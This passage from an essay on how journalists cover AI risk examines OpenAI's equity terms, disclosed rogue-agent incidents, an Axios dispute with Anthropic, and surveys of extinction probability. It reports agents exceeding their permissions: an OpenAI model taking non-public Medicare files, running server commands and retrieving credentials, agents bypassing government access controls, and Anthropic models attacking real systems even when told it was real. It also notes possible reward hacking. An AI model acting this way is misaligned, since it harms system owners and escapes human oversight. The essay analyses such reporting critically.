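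Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. The following Wednesday Piper published more documents. One, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave the company very broad power to take shares back. Gizmodo wrote that the leak suggested he did know. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it made his apology much less convincing.

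OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the clauses against criticism from its standard exit papers, and to release former staff from those they had signed unless the clauses bound both sides. The evidence that Piper's work caused this is far better than the evidence that any book on AI risk changed a law, because the terms had been in place for at least a year and OpenAI abandoned them within about a week of her first article.

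Former employees gained the most, but later reporters also benefited, because people who had worked on safety at OpenAI could now speak without risking their savings. Piper depended on insiders as much as any reporter in this history, but Vox published documents, so readers didn't have to trust her sources. It would have been useful to know how many people had signed and whether rival companies used similar terms.

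### Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a web page listing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. OpenAI often took months to discover them. In one case, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September.

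Another agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. OpenAI did not name the website, and did not immediately answer when Forlini asked. She did help readers understand the incidents by citing an essay in which Yoshua Bengio suggested that automated graders had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating in earlier training.

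The best-documented case is in Australia. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures and obtained non-public files from a Medicare statistics service. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a small site's summary of other outlets' reporting, gives most of these dates:

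| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access to the Medicare service |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this in a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
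| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells reporters in New York |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

The government therefore waited 84 days. In *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had not known about the breach. That explains the delay until mid-August, but not the three or four weeks between the discovery and the email. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner.

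Australian officials were also slow, taking five days to pass on OpenAI's email and another week to ask the company for details. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) later used emails and texts to report on delays in Canberra. The public heard about the breach from Albanese, not OpenAI (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

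One reporter checked part of the story without anyone's cooperation. For *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), the cybersecurity news site The Record examined archived copies of the portal's code. They showed that the portal directed visitors to a data source that required no login, so the model may simply have followed the portal's instructions. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

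Martin's explanation may be incomplete. Four days later OpenAI said that the model had also run commands on the server and retrieved credentials, which is harder to blame on a badly configured website. The agent's activity logs would help settle the question, but when Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released them. Both had reasons to prefer their own version, since Albanese could present a foreign company as the culprit and OpenAI could get credit for investigating itself. The claim that the model did not access anyone's medical records also depends on what OpenAI and the government have said.

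News organisations chose very different words for OpenAI's next disclosure, on 25 September. CBS News' headline, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, continued "after going rogue". An Associated Press story, which Global News ran as *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, described the agents as interacting with the sites "in unexpected ways". "Going rogue" suggests rebellion, while "engaged with" could describe an ordinary visit to a website. Neither headline explains how the agents got the data.

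Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The models had been practising cyberattacks there, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

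The Axios headline includes the words "during testing" but omits that the models had been told none of it was real. That detail makes the incidents sound less alarming, though it does not entirely excuse the models. Anthropic reported that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This finding deserved at least as much attention as the original accident.

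Anthropic judged that the misbehaviour had stayed "within a narrow scope" and was unlikely to occur in ordinary use. It released the transcript of that experiment, so outside researchers can check part of its analysis, but they can't search the other 481 million transcripts. The Next Web reported Anthropic's statement that it had notified everyone affected. Reporters should ask how long each of them waited to be notified, as Albanese publicly did about Australia.

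Outsiders sometimes find incidents themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed an Australian health agency and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Reporters can compare findings from a lab like Transluce with a company's own list of incidents.

### Axios, Amodei and unnamed insiders

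On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described a "consensus" among "some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions.

Readers cannot check this claim. A consensus among some employees could mean five people or five hundred, and someone familiar with a discussion need not work at Anthropic. A day earlier, Axios had said that a different story about unreleased models drew on more than two dozen sources. A similar count of sources here, and some indication of the employees' teams, would have made the claim much easier to judge without exposing anyone.

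Mills's evidence about Amodei himself is better because it was public. Amodei told the New York Times in February that he favoured leaving decisions to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he suggested an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. Mills also reported Amodei's view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

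The headline on her article, "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", went further than the reporting. Her first sentence was about "some decision-making power", and she wrote that critics feared a slippery slope from there to surrendering free will. Amodei responded to the headline. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quoted him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

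That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't deal with the essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic. According to Castro, Amodei pointed to other essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. A reporter could have asked him whether he still thinks the economy in his essay would be acceptable, and who could overrule the AI.

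An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length, but Mills's article gives Anthropic's spokesperson one sentence. Axios's statement that it stands by the story also gives readers no new evidence. Amodei's own words strongly support Axios's narrower claim that he favours leaving some important decisions to AI. Its claim about his employees may be true, but readers have only Axios's reputation to judge it by.

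Rival companies benefited from the dispute. Mills quoted Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang defending human control. Mills also quoted Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who called the opposite view extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety. OpenAI has paid for four of Axios's local newsrooms. Nothing suggests that this funding affected the story, but readers should know about it when an article quotes OpenAI's leaders criticising a competitor.

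Axios also got a second article within nine hours. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported Amodei's complaint that rivals repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. A reporter could check this more easily than anyone's private beliefs, by comparing what each company lets its agents do without asking a person first.

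### A statement timed for a share sale

A week before the Axios article, and a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center had also released the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement used much the same method, a short text signed by famous people and published when reporters would be looking for stories.

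*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors. Its signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, pointed out that the signers rarely agree about AI. That made the list surprising, which is very useful to a reporter on deadline.

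The statement does not mention extinction or anyone's death, but the headline of Combs (2026), *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, uses a quotation that does not appear in the statement. The headline of Frank (2026) on the Swiss site watson, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (roughly, "right on time for the market debut"), emphasized the timing instead. Frank counted about 430 signatures by Thursday evening.

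The Center for AI Safety was less clear about its own part. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the Center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signers. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the Center. Constantin was right to name the organiser in her first paragraph, because an organisation that joins a coalition sounds less like a campaigner than one that assembled it.

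Outsiders can check several of the charges. Constantin reported the Center's complaint that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and anyone can compare the old and new versions of the company's policy. Whether Anthropic is "safe" is a judgement, and reporters could have asked signers which company they considered safer. They could also have mentioned that some signers run AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs River AI.

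The Center's statement received prominent coverage but seems not to have deterred investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share sale ever. The Center has received millions of dollars from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, yet it attacked the company on the eve of the sale. That doesn't fit well with the view that safety donors have bought coverage that favours Anthropic.

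### Alarm, praise or argument

Access journalism, in which reporters go easy on the people they need, seems to occur in stories about products. In the years before ChatGPT, articles that quoted only people invested in a product were mostly favourable. But reporters could write frightening stories about blackmail and break-ins without losing access, because Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the alarming facts themselves. The companies' influence shows more in the body of these stories, where reporters often don't challenge the companies' own judgement of how serious an incident was.

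Reporters' dependence on insiders seems to push coverage of AI risk mainly towards whatever the insiders are arguing about. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, presented a dispute between elite researchers and their employers as a rebellion. The Axios dispute and the statement on Anthropic were also largely about which company or faction the public should trust. Conflict between well-known people is easy to report and produces a reply the next day. Finding out what an AI agent did on a government server takes much more work and may depend on logs that nobody will release.

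These cases are too few to show how common this is, and insiders sometimes argue about things the public needs to know. Whether companies should hand important decisions to AI matters to everyone, however Axios got the story. But people outside the argument get little say in it. Most coverage of the Medicare breach quoted OpenAI, politicians and security experts, although the data came from a service that Australians pay for and that OpenAI's model had entered without their permission.

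## How to report a catastrophe whose probability experts dispute

Reporters who cover insiders' warnings have to decide how much evidence a claim of extinction needs to deserve serious attention. Hashim asked newsrooms to investigate AGI even though the people predicting it might be wrong. Philip Ball complained that interviewers let insiders talk about extinction without asking for evidence. Two weeks after Coxon resigned, Linehan complained in the Irish Times column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

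### When a small chance is enough

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote a reply to Nature's editorial with Connelly, thinks the standard should depend on how much damage a mistake would do. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could kill someone. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

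His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew. NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

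The Thiokol engineers' warning was partly speculative, because they had no large trials to rely on, but NASA should still have delayed the launch. Calling a risk speculative only describes the evidence for it. Price admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the engineers had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the AI that worries people.

His argument gives editors a reason to investigate extinction, not to believe in it. How much attention it deserves depends on the probability. Multiplying that by the 8 billion people alive gives the expected loss:

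0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives

These are averages, not predictions, since extinction would either kill everyone or not happen. AI extinction is one of the most important subjects a newspaper could cover if the chance of it is 1%. At one in a million, it still deserves some attention, but so do many other dangers that get very little. The case for heavy coverage therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

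### Why the probabilities are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why the probability of extinction from AI is so hard to estimate. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No similar theory exists for AI, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario only combines several guesses.

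Estimates of the probability rest on personal judgement, and they differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects had a median of 0.38%. The experts' median implies an expected loss of 240 million lives, and the forecasters' implies about 30 million.

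A good track record does not settle which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who never gives a probability below 1%, even for far rarer events. A common scoring method would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates.

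Price replies that people often have to act on imprecise, disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, the researcher Katja Grace argues that every AI policy is a bet on some guess about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a guess themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

The two sides disagree most about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to limit others' freedom, and Price puts it on people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe. Reporters don't have to choose between them, because a news story doesn't restrict anyone. They can accept Price's reason for investigating without treating a guess as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and reporters who print a forecast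 should include that explanation.

Price's principle seems to let anyone demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The problem gets worse if the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, because then almost any probability is enough. Price answers that we should consider the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. The second answer is weak, because a mugger can claim a high probability too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe them if they gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years.

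A better test for an editor is whether reporters can investigate the risk. They can examine how an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face, or ask what Anthropic would do if it lost control of a model, but they would have nothing similar to investigate about an invented alien invasion.

### How half of AI researchers came to predict a 10% chance of extinction

Since 2023 many news stories have reported that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. AI Impacts lists five New York Times pieces that cited the results.

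AI Impacts asked survey respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", got at least 10% from 48% of respondents and zero from 25%. AI Impacts also asked smaller groups more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger survey in 2023 that repeated these questions.

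| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

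Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The median estimate for it was still higher in both years, possibly because different people answered each question, or because a specific danger is easier to imagine.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) brought the statistic to a wide audience that March in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane that half its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that AI Impacts had surveyed over 700 researchers and that half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". But that wording is closest to the survey question whose median answer was 5%. The 10% median came from the question about losing control, which only 162 people answered.

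The aeroplane comparison is also misleading. Engineers know how planes crash, and these had built the plane in question, whereas the researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist, with no time limit on their forecasts.

In a talk with Raskin quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, Harris used the right question but mentioned only extinction, leaving out the part about disempowerment.

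In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin calculated that the claim rested on 81 people, half of the 162 who answered the question. He was right that "half of AI researchers" overstated the evidence, but he wrongly treated everyone else as having failed to answer, when AI Impacts had shown each question to only a random selection of respondents. A random group of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is good enough for a rough figure. The larger 2023 survey found much the same. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

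It is harder to tell whether the people who replied were typical. AI Impacts reported that 2,778 people replied to its 2023 survey, or 15% of the 18,459 with working email addresses. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from a "doomer" perspective. Others objected that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism and had left AI ethics conferences out of its survey.

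Grace's best reply is that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Worried researchers therefore probably did not produce the result by replying in large numbers. But this does not show that the estimates are reliable, since some came from people who had barely considered the subject.

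Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction and that there is some evidence the share was low, which is a serious problem for any headline about AI wiping out humanity.

Some outlets made simpler mistakes with the 2023 results. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Those researchers had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so many of them may have thought it very unlikely. IFLScience called the 5% median a mean. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

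The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when researchers showed them examples of rare events and asked for odds. By comparison, an expected loss of 80 million lives is 10,000 times larger than one of 8,000. AI researchers may be less easily swayed by wording, and Grace doubts that someone who meant one in a million would write 5%.

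Researchers have also been badly wrong about a forecast that others can check. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but it took about three. The error shows that they underestimated AI's progress, but not that they underestimated the danger.

Later surveys do not provide a better estimate of extinction risk. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

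In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. In a 2023 survey, about 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Opinion may well have shifted after the summer's events, but the two surveys offered different choices, and researchers can want a slowdown for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

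### What a p(doom) measures

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster. Axios listed several of these estimates after Coxon resigned, and others appear in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) and in a footnote to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Jones complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". They should also ask what each number refers to.

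| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction by AI | By 2100 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction | Within ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Within 30 years | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not reported | Axios |
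| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | No period given | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |

A reporter who wrote that experts' estimates range from 3% to 70% would be combining answers to different questions. Williams's figure assumes that nobody intervenes, so he may think the real risk is much lower if he expects governments to act. Amodei's figure includes disasters that humanity might survive. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates look similar but cover different periods, and Hubinger expects at least as much risk in ten years as Hinton's lower figure gives for 30.

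Readers may also misunderstand what a 10% estimate means. Axios explained that people inside a lab may use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane or take a drug at those odds. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

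### Why the climate precedent does not fit

Hashim and Weiss-Blatt both worry about false balance, though they disagree about which side gets too much weight. The best-known evidence of false balance is a 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff of how four leading American newspapers covered climate change between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Climate scientists had largely rejected the second view, so equal attention misled readers.

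Reporters cannot correct AI coverage the same way, because experts have no agreed position to measure it against. Snoswell and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that there was no consensus among experts on whether or how AI might cause extinction. An editor who gave one side most of the space would present an open question as settled.

Giving two opposing camps equal space can mislead readers too, because most researchers belong to neither. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A debate between someone certain of doom and someone certain of safety would leave out these researchers, and interviewing one of them would be more accurate.

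The lesson from climate reporting does apply to narrower questions with good evidence. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and a reporter should not balance that fact with a quote from someone who doubts that AI can escape a test environment. Experts can still disagree about whether the break-in makes extinction more likely.

### Two versions of one paragraph

Hubinger's estimate is a good example because so many outlets reported it. An invented but typical careless version might read:

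> Experts warn of a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2036. The figure comes from inside Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology.

This turns one man into several experts, drops the word "above" and suggests that Anthropic calculated the figure. A more careful version would be longer:

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote on X that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. The figure is his personal judgement. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Other experts disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, puts the risk below 0.01%. A proven way to control AI far more capable than people would be a good reason to lower these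 estimates, and repeated failures to control weaker systems would be a reason to raise them.

The LeCun figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)*. The paragraph still doesn't adequately explain the basis for Hubinger's estimate, because the missing plan explains why he is worried but not why he chose 10% over 1% or 50%. The last sentence gives the writer's view of what should change the estimates, and Hubinger's own view would be better. A reporter would have to ask him about both.

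A headline has no room for all this, but it can still attribute the claim to a person and state it accurately. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) attributes the claim but slightly weakens it. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone, and separately put the chance that it will at more than 10%. The headline merges these into a 10% chance that AI "could" do so, which is a weaker claim.

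Television interviewers have even less time, but it would help if they asked experts what would make them lower their estimates. Victoria Derbyshire could have asked Hinton this when he told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".
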